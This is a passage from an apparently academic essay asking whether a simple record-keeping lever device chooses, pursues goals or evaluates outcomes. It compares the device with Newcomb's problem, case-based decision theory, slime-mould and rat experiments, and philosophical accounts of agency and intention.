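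The device can be wrong, but that alone isn't enough to conclude that it doesn't choose. A person who saw only the last column would press L too, and we would say that the person had chosen badly. But if someone then mentioned that L had mostly been tried with a full feeder, the person could reconsider. The device couldn't, because it has nowhere to store that fact and no step in its program that could use it. It treats what happened after an action as what would happen if it took that action now, and this seems a better reason to deny that it chooses than the fact that it can be wrong.

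To choose between actions, a system needs to relate each action to what would be the case if it took that action. This relation is hard to define. Drescher calls it the "would be-if" relation and admits that he has no formal theory of it. The philosopher David Lewis and the computer scientist Judea Pearl have both proposed formal accounts, but Drescher says theirs aren't necessarily the right ones for making choices. He also thinks an agent can have a choice about things its action doesn't cause, and he uses a puzzle called Newcomb's problem to argue for this.

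In Newcomb's problem, a player can take a sealed box alone or take it along with a transparent box that holds $1,000. The sealed box holds $1 million or nothing. A benefactor has already simulated the player accurately and put in the million only if the simulated player took the sealed box alone. The contents can't change now, so taking both boxes always yields $1,000 more than taking the sealed box alone. Many people conclude that taking both is rational. Drescher recommends taking only the sealed box, because if the player took only that box, the million would be there.

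A record-keeping agent that had tried both options many times, with a million dollars counting as success, would take only the sealed box, as Drescher recommends. Its success rate would be close to 1 for the sealed box alone and close to 0 for both boxes. It would be relying on past correlations, as it did with the feeder, where they led it to the worse lever. The link between pressing L and a full feeder ended with the training, whereas the benefactor's prediction will also match the agent's next action. The records look the same in both cases, so the agent can't tell whether a correlation will continue.

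### A theory of human choice built on records

If remembered results were the wrong material for choosing, a good deal of human choice might be in trouble as well. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1995), in *Case-Based Decision Theory*, suggest that people deciding under uncertainty rely at least partly on how well each act turned out in similar cases. Their theory represents each remembered case as a problem, an act and a result, much like the device's records of goal, action and outcome. The person ranks the acts by this formula and takes the one with the highest value:

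`U(a) = sum of s(p, q) × u(r), over all remembered cases (q, a, r)`

Here p is the present problem, q is a past problem in which the person took act a, and r is the result. The function s measures how similar the two problems are, and u gives the value of the result. For the device, s is 1 if the past goal matches the present one and 0 otherwise, and u is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. With the dial set to food, the original records therefore give U(L) = 8 and U(R) = 2.

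These are totals, whereas the device compares averages, and the two can rank acts differently. A lever with 8 successes in 10 tries has a higher total than a lever with 2 in 2 (8 against 2) but a lower average (0.8 against 1). An average doesn't rise just because an act has been tried more often. Totals in this simple form have a worse fault, because a failure doesn't change them. If L stopped giving food, a device that used totals would press it forever, while the averaging device would stop after 31 failures. The full theory avoids this by measuring results relative to an aspiration level, so that a disappointing result counts against an act.

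A later paper, *Act similarity in case-based decision theory* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1997), deals with acts that nobody has tried, which the original formula values at zero. It gives the example of a woman thinking of buying a house in a neighbourhood where she used to own a different one. She has never lived in the new house, but her experience of the old one will surely affect her decision. The paper therefore measures similarity between problem-act pairs, so driving on the left in New York can resemble driving on the right in London. Suppose an engineer adds a third lever, M, to the device, and a similarity measure counts M as half like L and not at all like R. M then starts with a value of 0.5 × 8 = 4 for food, so it ranks above R before anyone has pressed it.

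The theory in the same paper assumes little about what goes on inside a chooser. Gilboa and Schmeidler imagine changing the results in a person's memory and asking which act the person would then prefer. If the answers meet certain conditions, some set of similarity weights will reproduce all of them. The main condition is additivity: if two histories of results each favour one act over another, then a history formed by adding the two together, result by result, must favour it too. The device meets this condition because, for a fixed set of tries, a lever's rate is a sum of its results, each weighted by one divided by the number of tries. These weights change as the record grows, which breaks a further condition that Gilboa and Schmeidler state for a similarity function that doesn't depend on memory. But all of these conditions concern which act goes with which history, so a giant table that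 copied the device would meet exactly the same ones, and McCarthy would say that the table chose nothing.

Pape and Kurtz (2013), in *Evaluating Case-based Decision Theory*, tested whether the theory describes real people by writing a program that follows it and comparing the program's errors with people's errors in classification experiments. The experiments use eight objects that differ in three features, such as shape, colour and size. A person sees one object at a time, guesses which of two categories it belongs to, and then learns the right answer. The objects can be divided into categories in six ways. In the easiest, one feature settles the category, and in the hardest, all three matter. The human data came from two earlier experiments and consisted of average error rates for each division over 25 blocks of trials. In one experiment, the objects differed in features that people easily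 tell apart, and in the other, they differed in hue, brightness and saturation, which are harder to separate.

The program reproduced much of the human pattern in both experiments, including roughly which divisions were hard and how quickly errors declined. A leading psychological model called ALCOVE fitted better, with a mean squared error of 0.06 against the program's 0.17 in the first experiment and 0.10 against 0.17 in the second. The program needed several adjustments to resemble people. With a perfect memory, it never made more than ten mistakes, and none after the sixteenth trial, which is far better than people do. In the best fit to the first experiment, it had a 70% chance of recalling each case and its target success rate was 80%. It also had to learn which features to attend to, which wasn't necessary in the second experiment.

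Two of the variants that Pape and Kurtz tried are especially close to the record-keeping agent. One treated each object as similar only to itself, which amounts to giving every object its own row. All six divisions were equally hard for this variant, which is clearly not true of people. The other used averages instead of totals. It fitted the human data about as well overall, but in a few runs the program put every object in the same category and its error rate stayed at 50%. This looks like the way the device gets stuck on one lever, and Pape and Kurtz rejected the variant because people don't seem to behave that way.

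So the best evidence for the theory supports something like the device, but with graded similarity, patchy recall and a standard of success added. Pape and Kurtz also report an earlier study of housing data, in which past cases explained rents better than general rules did, but general rules explained sale prices better. They claim only to have predicted behaviour, not to have shown how anyone's mind works. Still, the results make it harder to argue that a system that only consults its past results could not behave like a human chooser.

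### A slime mould with two options

*Physarum polycephalum*, a slime mould, is a single large cell without neurons that creeps over surfaces in search of food. Reid, MacDonald and colleagues (2016) gave it a two-armed bandit problem in *Decision-making without a brain*. They placed about 0.025 grams of the mould between two arms, which were strips of agar 31 mm long. Each arm was made up of 1 mm blocks, some containing oats and the rest blank. The first block on each arm contained food so that the mould would start to explore both. A camera took a picture every ten minutes for up to 48 hours, and the researchers counted the arm whose far end the mould reached first as the chosen one.

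When the arms were equally good, the mould explored both equally. In other tests, one arm had more food blocks (8 against 4, 16 against 8, or 16 against 11), sometimes evenly spaced and sometimes in random positions. In the hardest version, both arms had eight food blocks at random positions, but the oat concentration varied from block to block and was twice as high overall on one arm. In every test with unequal arms, significantly more than half of the moulds finished the better arm first. With 8 evenly spaced blocks against 4, they typically explored for about seven sites and then advanced only along the better arm. With random positions, they explored for about eleven. The worse arm often had the better first few sites, so the moulds weren't just following the first food they found.

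The researchers then compared ten possible rules for the mould's movements. One was to move towards the arm with the highest average of food found per site, which is essentially the device's own rule. Another was the Gittins index, an optimal but laborious method for problems of this kind. The rule that best predicted the movements was simpler than the optimal methods:

`chance of moving right = food sites found on the right / food sites found on both arms`

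Each count starts at one. If the mould has found four food sites on the right and one on the left, the counts are 5 and 2, and the chance of moving right is 5/7, or about 71%. The rule uses totals and ignores how many blank sites the mould has met, so it resembles the formula of case-based decision theory more than the device. It resembles MENACE even more closely, because the chance of a move in MENACE also depends on the number of beads for that move. A rule in which the mould simply senses nearby food and moves toward it predicted the movements poorly.

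Reid and colleagues conclude that the mould compares the quality of its options and decides between them. Its behaviour supports this if choosing is a matter of behaviour. But they also point out that the mould could follow the rule without any central comparison. Small parts of the cell pulse faster when they touch food, neighbouring parts speed up with them, and fluid flows in that direction. The two arms may be competing for the same body, with no step that compares their totals. If so, the device has a better claim than the mould to be comparing its options, because its program contains an explicit line that does this.

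The study also separates choosing well from learning to choose well. The researchers tested each mould only once, so it could not have improved with practice. They attribute the efficiency of its strategy to evolution. The device also didn't learn its rule of taking the highest rate through practice, because a programmer supplied it.

### Stricter requirements

Some philosophers and scientists would say that neither the mould nor the device comes close to choosing. Davoody Beni (2026), in *Agency as a functional kind*, defines an agent by the ability to make counterfactual models of the outcomes of its actions. He intends the definition to be inclusive, covering artificial systems as well as natural ones. The device probably still doesn't meet it. Its only entry for R under "food" is the rate 0.2, which might just count as a claim about what would happen if it pressed R. But the only outcome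 in that claim is "success", and what counts as success depends on the dial. A model-based version of the device, which stored what each lever brings, would probably meet the definition. It would press the same levers as the original in ordinary use, and it would satisfy McCarthy's formula.

Other recent work draws much the same boundary. A paper quoted in the post *refinement of active inference agency ontology* divides behaviour into reactive, sentient and intentional kinds. It identifies the reactive kind with model-free reinforcement learning, including systems that select actions from a lookup table, and reserves planning for systems that weigh up future observations. Friston and Constant (2026) require an agent's actions to rest on beliefs and desires, to follow from a model of the world, and to be causally traceable to internal states. The device fails the second requirement because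 it has no model of the world, but it meets the third better than any animal does, because anyone can trace a press back to the two numbers behind it.

A different kind of requirement is that the agent be free and aware. Hanna, in *The Refutation of Compatibilism and Soft Determinism*, holds that an agent with free will can consciously choose to do what it wants or refrain from doing so, and that no irresistible inner or outer force compels or prevents it. Nothing in the device's program suggests consciousness, and the program has no way to refrain. An engineer could add "press nothing" to its list of actions, but the device would take that option only when "press nothing" had the highest rate.

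Whether the device could press R for food when L has the higher rate depends on the meaning of "could". McCarthy proposes disconnecting a machine's outputs and replacing them with signals from outside. The machine "can" do whatever some sequence of those signals would achieve. By this definition the device can press R but won't. The same is true of a device wired to the two-line card, because the definition doesn't depend on what normally produces the signals. McCarthy's "can" identifies the options that a machine's position gives it, and a defender of Hanna's view would reply that such options are no use to something that can't help taking one of them. The two sides disagree just as much about people, so studying the device can't settle the matter.

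Requiring a chooser to deliberate also has awkward results for people. McCarthy accepts that much human action involves no comparison of consequences, and that practice often replaces comparison with an automatic response. A learner driver may think about whether to brake, while an experienced one just brakes. If choice requires deliberation, the driver has stopped choosing to brake by getting better at driving. More broadly, philosophers have tended to start from fully intentional human action, and Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, argues that this makes it difficult to say anything positive about simpler forms of agency. For example, a list of the human abilities that the record-keeping agent lacks would leave out the comparison it makes before every press.

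## Storing a goal: are the system's states goal-directed?

The dial sets which pair of rates the device compares, so a setting named after a result controls what the device does. But the name can't make food a goal, because the device would work the same way if the settings were marked with painted colours instead.

Psychologists have had a similar difficulty with rats. When a hungry rat presses a food lever, its behavior may be goal-directed, meaning it presses because it wants the food, or habitual, meaning it presses regardless of what the lever delivers.

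### Belief and desire in animals

In 1990, the psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson proposed a way to tell these cases apart, which they defended against two critics in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* (1995). They argued that an action deserves an explanation in terms of beliefs and desires only if experiments show that it depends on a belief that the action causes some outcome and on a desire for that outcome. The belief and desire must also combine rationally, so that the action changes in a sensible direction when either changes.

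*Actions and Habits* (2018) calls these the belief criterion and the desire criterion. Experimenters test the desire criterion by changing how much the outcome is worth to the animal. The belief criterion also requires this change to affect the action through the link between the action and its outcome. A rat that pressed less only because illness had made it listless would not meet the belief criterion.

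Heyes and Dickinson insist on experiments because people too readily explain behaviour by beliefs and desires, and are tempted to do so even for sunflowers that turn to the light. Watching an animal in its usual surroundings doesn't show whether beliefs and desires cause its behaviour. Evolution has fitted the behaviour to those surroundings, so it looks sensible there even if no belief causes it. The two cases can be told apart only when the animal's actions stop having their usual results.

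In one example, a pigeon had learned that food followed a small visual signal, and it pecked at the signal. In the test, food came only if the bird did not peck. After enough pecks without food, the signal lost its attraction and the bird stopped. Food then followed the signal again, and the bird started pecking again. It went through two full cycles in 40 trials. If the bird had pecked because it believed that pecking brought food, it should not have started again, because not pecking had just brought food.

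The device does better than the pigeon. Suppose food comes whenever the device does not press L. Starting from the original records, it presses L 31 times without getting food, then tries R and gets food, which it records as a success for R. R's rate rises from 0.2 to 0.27 and keeps rising, so the device stays with R. When the pigeon got food by holding back, the food made the signal attractive again. The device instead records each result for the lever it pressed, so its presses at least depend on what followed earlier presses.

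### Making the food aversive

The classic test of desire is outcome devaluation. In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and also gave them a second kind regardless of pressing. The rats received the two foods on separate days in the first experiment, and in strict alternation within each session in the second. The experimenters then made one group ill after eating the food the lever had earned, so that those rats developed an aversion to it. A control group was given an aversion to the free food instead.

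Next, the rats had an extinction test, in which they could press the lever but pressing it produced nothing. The food is withheld because otherwise a rat could discover by pressing that the lever now brought something nasty, even if it hadn't known beforehand what the lever produced. With no food coming, the rat has to combine two things it learned separately, that pressing brings this food and that this food is bad.

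In both experiments, rats with an aversion to the food they had got by pressing the lever pressed less than the controls, which had an aversion to a different food. Later tests confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong.

Turning the dial is the closest the device comes to a change of desire. When the dial goes from food to water, the device switches from L to R on the next press, much as a rat might when it stops being hungry and becomes thirsty. But a device wired to the two-line card would switch just as quickly, because each machine only has to read a different row.

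Rats don't always switch so readily. Heyes and Dickinson describe experiments in which a shift from hunger to thirst changed what rats did to get a sucrose solution only if they had previously consumed both the solution and food pellets while thirsty. The rats had to learn what each was worth to them when thirsty. Tasting the solution and pellets wouldn't help the device, which needs practice pressing the levers with the dial set to water.

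Suppose the dial stays at food. An engineer poisons the food that L gives to one copy of the device, and poisons some other food for a second copy. In an extinction test, both copies press L 31 times and then try R. Their programs and numbers are identical, so the poisoning cannot make them behave differently. By the standard of the rat experiments, the device does not press L out of a desire for the food.

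The device could slowly learn about the poison if the engineer rewired the sensor to report poisoned food as a failure. If L went on delivering it, the device would stop pressing L after 31 presses and about 25 portions of poison. The extinction test is designed to rule out this kind of relearning.

Suppose the device also had a part outside the table that detected illness after a meal and turned the dial away from food. The device would then stop pressing L for food at once. But the dial has only one setting for food, so illness from either food would turn it away, and the device would treat the two foods alike, whereas the rats treated them differently. To match the rats, the device would need a setting for each food and a separate training period under each setting.

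### Making the pressing useless

To test belief, an experimenter can leave the food as attractive as ever and make the pressing irrelevant. Psychologists call this contingency degradation. Hammond (1980), in *The effect of contingency upon the appetitive conditioning of free-operant behavior*, used 57 rats that pressed a lever for water. Rats press when they like, so in many experiments the rate of pressing itself affects how likely the reward is. Hammond avoided this by setting the chances second by second, with one probability of water for a second in which the rat pressed and another for a second in which it did not. The difference between the two measures how much pressing helps:

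`contingency = chance of water with a press - chance of water without a press`

If water is as likely without a press as after one, the contingency is zero and the rat loses nothing by leaving the lever alone. An animal that grasps this should press less, even though the water is as good as before and follows a press just as often. In *Re-aligning models of habitual and goal-directed decision-making*, Miller, Ludvig and colleagues cite Hammond's work among the standard evidence that animals change a rewarded action when the reward stops depending on it.

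The device can't do this. Suppose food now arrives on 80% of occasions whatever the device does. If food never came without a press before, the contingency has dropped from 0.8 to zero. But L's record stays at about 0.8, so the device goes on pressing L. It stores the chance of food after a press but not the chance without one, so it can compare L with R's past record but not with doing nothing.

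An extra row for "press nothing" fixes this. If the device waits ten times while the free food is coming, it will record about 8 successes in 10 for waiting, the same as for L. A small penalty for pressing, such as 0.05, then breaks the tie. L is worth 0.75 and waiting is worth 0.8, so the device waits.

The repair works quickly only if the row is new. Suppose the device had also waited ten times during its original training, when waiting brought nothing. The row would start at 0 in 10, and the device would never choose to wait. If it picked at random among its three options on one occasion in ten, it would wait about once in 30 occasions. It would have to wait about 150 times on average before waiting overtook L, which would take some 4,500 occasions. Dickinson has suggested that something similar happens to animals after long training. An animal that presses at a high, steady rate rarely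 experiences what happens when it doesn't press, so it loses track of the difference that pressing makes.

With the new row, the device responds to a change in contingency but still not to a change in the food's value, so a single verdict on whether it is goal-directed would be misleading. *Fractionating the all-or-nothing definition of goal-directed and habitual decision-making* makes this point about animal experiments. The original definition of goal-directed control requires sensitivity to both value and contingency, but researchers often test one and then label the whole behaviour. The paper recommends limiting the conclusion to what the experimenter changed.

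### Recording what came out

A small redesign gets the device past the devaluation test. The original program records only success or failure for the current goal, but suppose it stored what came out instead. Assuming that the levers work the same way whatever the dial shows, the original 40 training presses might have produced these records:

| Lever | Food came | Water came | Nothing came | Presses |
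|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | 16 | 2 | 2 | 20 |
| R | 4 | 12 | 4 | 20 |

The rates are still 0.8 and 0.2 for food, and 0.1 and 0.6 for water. But every press now counts towards both goals, so each rate is based on 20 presses instead of 10. The table is also slightly smaller. It needs only six numbers, because the number of presses that brought nothing can be found by subtraction.

The advantage is greatest when a goal is new. If both devices had been trained only with the dial at food, the original would press L by default when the dial was first turned to water. The redesigned device would press R, because it would already have recorded that R gave water in 6 of 10 presses, even though those 6 had failed to bring food.

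The new table also keeps what a lever brings separate from what that result is worth. The program can multiply one by the other:

`score of a lever = chance of food × value of food + chance of water × value of water`

Suppose food is worth 1 and water 0.5. L scores 0.8 + 0.05 = 0.85 and R scores 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5, so the device presses L. If the food becomes aversive, with a value of -1, L's score drops to -0.75 and R's to 0.1. The device switches to R without having pressed either lever again, so it passes the extinction test.

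An engineer, or an added part that responds to illness, still has to lower the value of food, just as some process in a rat has to connect the food with feeling ill. But in the redesigned device the new value applies to the food itself, so it changes the scores of all the levers that bring food at once. Each score changes by an amount that depends on how often that lever brings food.

The next table compares the variants when the device gets no further food after the aversion and pressing carries the small penalty described above.

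| Variant | Dial turns from food to water | Food becomes aversive | Food also comes free at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-line card | Switches to R | Stays with L | Stays with L |
| Record-keeping agent | Switches to R | Stays with L | Stays with L |
| Record-keeping agent with "press nothing" row | Switches to R | Stays with L | Stops pressing after enough waits |
| Records of what came out | Switches to R | Switches to R | Stays with L |
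| Records of what came out, with "press nothing" row | Switches to R | Switches to R | Stops pressing after enough waits |

Only the last variant responds to both changes that psychologists use as tests. A turn of the dial, shown in the first column, is the change an onlooker would be most likely to see, but it gives the same result for every variant.

### Habits that ignore results

The original device would usually be described as acting out of habit. The dial setting triggers a press because that press has succeeded under that setting before, and the records do not represent the food itself.

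Even the rats in the devaluation experiments were partly like this. They pressed less for the food that had made them ill, but they didn't stop. It is odd that goal-directed pressing would continue, or that habitual pressing would decline. Butterfill (2022) answers in *Lecture 02* that both kinds of process control the same action. The slides *minor action puzzle* quote Dickinson (2016), who speculated that the remaining pressing was habitual. *Actions and Habits* holds that the two systems' contributions add together. For example, if the goal-directed system contributed ten presses a minute and the habitual system six, devaluing the food could cut the rate from sixteen to six.

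People also sometimes act without regard to what a result is worth. Butterfill cites a study in which people with a strong habit of eating popcorn at the cinema ate more of it than others did, even when it was stale and they disliked it. Since people do have goals, this suggests that failing a devaluation test shows what controls a particular action, not whether the person has goals. The device differs from people because it has no second system that could pass the test on another occasion.

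Researchers commonly equate habits with model-free learning and goal-directed control with model-based learning. On this view, the device is habitual because it is model-free, and the redesigned version is goal-directed because its table is a simple model of what the levers do. Miller and colleagues think these pairings are wrong. They point to an older idea that habits form through repetition, whether or not a reward follows. A habit in this sense is "value-free" because it depends only on how often the animal has done the same thing in the same situation.

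A value-free version of the device would count presses and ignore results. After the original training it would have no preference, because it pressed each lever ten times under each goal. If something then made it press L for food 100 more times, the counts would be 110 to 10, and it would keep pressing L even if food never came again. The record-keeping agent also becomes slower to change with practice, but it would still switch. If 80 of the 100 extra presses succeeded and L then broke, it would switch after 331 failures, compared with 31 without the extra practice.

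Miller and colleagues simulated a learner that combines both kinds of control. For the first 1,000 trials, action A earned a reward half the time and action B never did, and then the two swapped. The part that tracked rewards soon favoured B, but the habit part kept favouring A until the learner had been choosing B consistently for some time. In their account, habits can therefore take over an action that some other process chose for its results. They say this arrangement reproduces the main findings about habits, including that long training strengthens them and that they are insensitive to devaluation and contingency degradation.

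They also use evidence from the brain to suggest that model-free and model-based learning may both belong to a single goal-directed system that works with expected value. Goal-directed and habitual behaviour depend on separate brain circuits, but the two kinds of learning seem to use largely overlapping ones, mostly those linked to goal-directed behaviour. The device stores expected values as success rates, so it counts as goal-directed under this scheme.

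That classification is awkward for a machine that fails both standard tests of goal-directed behaviour, and evidence from the brain can't help, since the device has no circuits to locate. But the proposal does identify a real difference between the device and a machine that only repeats itself, because the device stops pressing a lever as a result of the lever no longer working. The device therefore has no habits if "habit" means repetition regardless of results, but all its behaviour is habitual if the word means insensitivity to what a result is now worth.

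Miller and colleagues describe another proposal that distinguishes the two kinds of control by whether an agent has beliefs about the hidden state of its surroundings. Their example is a T-shaped maze with a reward in either the left or the right arm, and a coloured cue at the bottom that shows which arm has it. An agent without such beliefs goes straight to one arm and fails half the time, while an agent that can represent its own uncertainty visits the cue first.

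Suppose a third lever lit a lamp that showed which of the other levers would work next. The device would ignore this lever, because pressing it would never bring food directly and its success rate would stay at zero. The redesigned device would ignore it too, unless it also recorded what the lamp showed and could plan two presses ahead. A system can therefore pass the devaluation test with a very limited grasp of how to reach a goal.

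### Minimal and high-level goals

In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, the philosopher Leonard Dung distinguishes two levels of goal-directedness. On his account, a system is minimally goal-directed if it aims for certain states in many kinds of situation and tries to maintain them when something disturbs them. "Aims for" means only that describing the system this way helps to predict, understand or control it. All living things qualify, including bacteria that avoid noxious substances. A chess program may also qualify, since it can help to think of it as trying to capture the queen. A pocket calculator does not, because it doesn't keep seeking out any state.

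The device falls between the calculator and the chess program. It recovers from one sort of disturbance, because it tries R after L breaks. But it seeks food in only one situation, with only two movements, and Dung's definition requires many kinds of situation. It seems to meet the minimal standard weakly. Adding levers and exploration would strengthen the case that it is goal-directed without changing the kind of record it keeps.

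High-level goal-directedness requires goal-directed control. Dung defines this as separately representing how valuable outcomes are and which actions lead to them, and using both to calculate the expected value of each action. The redesigned device's formula does this, but the original device has only habitual control. Dung allows that habitual control shows preferences between states of the world, but says that only goal-directed control responds directly to the value of those states.

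### Acting for reasons

Some philosophers connect goal-directed control with the more elevated idea of acting for reasons. Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, argues that reinforcement learning systems can act for reasons if they use a model of their surroundings to search forward through the results of possible actions. His reason, in a passage that Dung quotes, is that such systems represent facts that count in favour of their actions, given their goals, and act on the basis of those facts. He credits other reinforcement learners with a minimal form of agency.

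The redesigned device arguably meets this description in the simplest possible way, with a search one step deep. It runs through the possible results of each lever, weighs them by their value, and presses the lever that comes out best. If food is worth having, the fact that L brings food 80% of the time is a reason to press L, and the device acts on that fact.

The original device doesn't store what its successes consisted of, so it can't register that the food has turned to poison. Its record of 8 successes in 10 tries also counts in favour of pressing L at first, but the record still favours L after the change, when those successes no longer count in favour of anything. Drawing a line between the two designs is therefore not arbitrary, even though their tables are about the same size.

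Dung objects that Butlin has only redescribed goal-directed control. Philosophers usually mean more than that by acting for reasons. They want the reasons to be the agent's own beliefs and desires, and many would not count a calculation in a person's motor system that the person cannot reflect on. Dung borrows a fairly liberal account of belief from Newen and Starzak. On this account, beliefs must be informational states that are separate from motivation, can combine with various motives and with one another, have some internal structure, and respond to new evidence.

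By this account, the redesigned device meets surprisingly many of the conditions. Its record that L brings food 80% of the time is stored separately from the value of food, works with any value food might have, links a lever to a result, and changes with each press. But the device can't combine this record with other information. If food could be exchanged for water at a second machine, for example, it couldn't put the two facts together. Dung also suggests that acting for reasons may require an agent to think about its reasons as reasons and to endorse or reject them. Neither version of the device does anything close to this, and the same is probably true of most animals that pass the devaluation test.

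### Intention without planning

The original device might press L with the intention of getting food even if it fails these tests, on the view that Ashton and Franklin (2022) defend in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*. They accept that a trained model-free system just looks up an action for its situation, and they compare this to fast, intuitive thinking in people, which some psychologists call System 1. But people do many things intentionally without planning them, so Ashton and Franklin think the lack of a plan doesn't settle whether an action is intentional.

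Ashton and Franklin's main argument starts from a definition by the legal philosopher R. A. Duff. A person does something with the intention of bringing about a result if they want the result, believe the action might bring it about, and act because of that belief. The definition doesn't mention planning. Ashton and Franklin suggest that a reward for a result can stand in for wanting it, and that evidence from training that one action is more likely than another to bring it about can stand in for the belief. The system then acts because of that evidence.

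The device fits this pattern well enough. It gets a 1 when food arrives with the dial at food, it has found L better than R, and it presses L for that reason. The belief is the weak point, because the device has compared L only with R and never with doing nothing, so it would press L just as often if pressing made no difference. Ashton and Franklin admit they may be stretching the word "belief", since a system without a model can't predict what its action will lead to.

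They therefore turn to another of Duff's tests, under which people intend an effect if they would consider their action a failure without it. This test fits the device better than the earlier ones, because the program records a failure when food doesn't come. It also separates intended results from side effects. If L rings a bell as well as giving food, a silent bell wouldn't count as a failure, so the device doesn't intend the ringing. By this test, it does intend the food, even after the food has become poisonous. It is unclear whether the device itself considers anything a failure, since it records one only because someone decided what the sensor would report.

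The comparison with human habits supports Ashton and Franklin's case less than it might seem to. They rely on the philosopher Markus Schlosser, who argues that habitual actions can be intentional. But as they report his view, the person must have consciously formed a relevant intention at some point, even if not on this occasion. The device never formed one, unlike a commuter who drives to work without thinking but once decided to drive there.

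Ashton and Franklin's motive is partly practical. Some laws define an offence, such as deception, by its purpose, and these laws couldn't be enforced against an algorithm if nobody could ascribe intentions to it. This is a good reason to want a workable definition of intent for machines, but it isn't evidence that machines have intentions in any other sense. Ashton and Franklin conclude that it may be possible to call model-free systems intentional only when we consider them together with the environment that trained them. This seems right for the device, since nobody could tell from its eight numbers that the successes had anything to do with food.

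### Whose goal is it?

If we have to look beyond the numbers to find the food, perhaps the goal lies outside them too. In the blog post *The Blue-Minimizing Robot*, Yvain imagines a robot that moves forward, sweeps the scene with a camera, and fires a laser at any part of the image that is blue enough. An observer would say its goal is to get rid of blue things. But when a grey projector casts a blue hologram, the robot fires repeatedly at the hologram and never at the projector. With a colour-inverting lens over the camera, it fires at yellow things and does nothing about the lens.

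Yvain concludes that the robot executes a program and isn't minimising anything. If the Department of Homeland Security built it to attack enemies in blue uniforms, the department had that goal, but the program doesn't contain it. Giving the robot a human-level intelligence that couldn't affect its behaviour would make no difference, because the robot would keep shooting yellow things even if that intelligence were horrified to see itself doing so.

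Unlike this robot, the record-keeping agent checks whether its actions work. Suppose the robot recorded whether the blue patch disappeared after each shot, and sometimes shot at other objects nearby. Its shots at the hologram would all fail, a shot at the projector would succeed, and after enough failures it would aim at the projector. The description "it is trying to get rid of the blue" would then predict the robot's behaviour in the hologram room, where that description failed before.

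The records would not help with the lens, because the robot would fire at a yellow object that looked blue, detect that the blue patch had vanished, and record a success. The device has the same weakness. If someone swapped the wires of its food and water sensors while the dial was at food, L's recorded success rate would fall, and after about 60 presses the device would switch to R. It would then record success 60% of the time while getting food 20% of the time. The device adjusts its behaviour to the sensor's signals, and only the designer's wiring connects those signals with food.

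A model would not remove this problem. A commenter on the post imagines a robot that represents the world as a grid of coloured cells, predicts that its laser will change the colour of a blue cell, and gives blue cells a negative value. Like the redesigned device, this robot acts on predicted results. But the world isn't a grid of coloured cells, so it's still unclear what the robot wants. Similarly, "food" in the redesigned device stands for whatever sets off the food sensor.

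The goal could still be the device's own even though a designer supplied it. Evolution supplied rats with hunger, yet a rat's desire for food is its own. Dung's notion of autonomy offers a more useful contrast. For Dung, a highly autonomous system can develop goals that its designer did not intentionally give it, as cats acquire new preferences during their lives. The device learns new ways to get food and water, but it can't add a setting to the dial. It can't turn the dial either, so somebody else decides whether it works for food or for water.

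## Marking an outcome as success: does the system evaluate?

The device records successes as 1s and failures as 0s. These marks are the closest thing in it to a judgement that something went well or badly. Whether the device makes that judgement itself depends on how each mark is assigned.

### Where the mark comes from

In the simplest arrangement, a sensor marks success. When a pellet falls into the food tray, it breaks a beam of light and the program receives a 1. Turning the dial to water just connects a different sensor. The engineer did any judging when wiring up the sensors.

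If crumbs kept breaking the beam, the engineer could also add a small scale and a line of code that counted food only if it weighed at least 50 milligrams. With this test, the device would apply a standard and sometimes reject what arrived, but it would apply a limit of 5 or 500 milligrams in the same way. Similarly, we wouldn't normally say that a clerk who marks multiple-choice papers from an answer key had judged the answers.

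Or the program could compare the result with the goal:

`mark = 1 if the thing that came matches the current goal; otherwise 0`

The device now stores its target and its result as separate items, and the mark depends on both. It seems fair to say that the device checks its own results, though only against a goal that somebody else set on the dial. The change is smaller than it looks, because the wiring behind the dial made the same comparison before. Tomasik (2014), in *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?*, remarks that in simple reinforcement learners it isn't always clear which parts of the code are the agent and which are its environment. An engineer could move the comparison from one to the other without changing any of the presses.

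### Working out what food is worth

In machine learning, a researcher usually writes the rule that assigns rewards. Someone training a self-driving car might reward quick arrival and penalise traffic offences. Juechems and Summerfield point out in *Where does value come from?* that animals have no such external source of rewards. An animal tastes an apple through its ordinary senses and has to infer what that taste is worth. They call this the reward paradox.

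Their answer builds on older theories of hunger and thirst. An animal has a desired level, or setpoint, for each of its needs, and an outcome is rewarding if it brings the animal closer to its setpoints overall:

`reward = distance from the setpoints before - distance after`

Suppose the device ran on stored food and water and had a setpoint for each. If it is 6 units short of food and 3 short of water, its straight-line distance from the setpoints (one of several measures the theory allows) is √(6² + 3²), or about 6.71. A unit of food cuts the distance to 5.83, a reward of 0.88, while a unit of water cuts it only to 6.32, a reward of 0.38. Once food is at its setpoint, with water still 3 units short, another unit of food overshoots and gives a reward of about -0.16, while a unit of water gives a reward of 1.

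These figures could serve as the values in the redesigned device, which records what each lever brings and multiplies that by what it is worth. When the device is short of both, L scores 0.74 and R scores 0.40, so it presses L. When the food store is full, L scores -0.03 and R scores 0.57, so it presses R. Nobody has to lower the value of food by hand. Juechems and Summerfield note that research on outcome devaluation has mostly ignored how the value changes, and a setpoint is one way to explain that change.

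This version has the best claim so far to be evaluating. The same pellet can be good or bad for the device, depending on the device's condition, and the device calculates which. But something else has to supply its setpoints. Juechems and Summerfield think it safe to assume that setpoints for food and water are innate, but say they don't know how people come to want to climb a mountain or become a lawyer. If people choose goals for their reward, and reward is progress towards a goal, the explanation is circular. Juechems and Summerfield suggest that simple needs give rise to more complex goals, that friends and advertisers supply others, and that the process is partly arbitrary. An engineer who types in the device's setpoints does roughly what evolution did for hunger, so it isn't obvious why the device should be disqualified from evaluating if animals aren't.

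Some of the evidence that people work this way comes from a game in which players filled a virtual zoo with lions and elephants and were paid according to whichever animal they had fewer of. Activity in one region at the front of the brain reflected how much a choice evened up the numbers, regardless of the total. Because the rules rewarded balance, the result doesn't show that people would seek it without being paid. Juechems and Summerfield concede a related limit, that both animals were ultimately converted into money. They also accept that setpoints can't explain everything. For example, animals keep eating after an experimenter puts food directly into their stomachs, and hungry animals will drink saccharine water, which doesn't feed them.

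### Storing failures instead of successes

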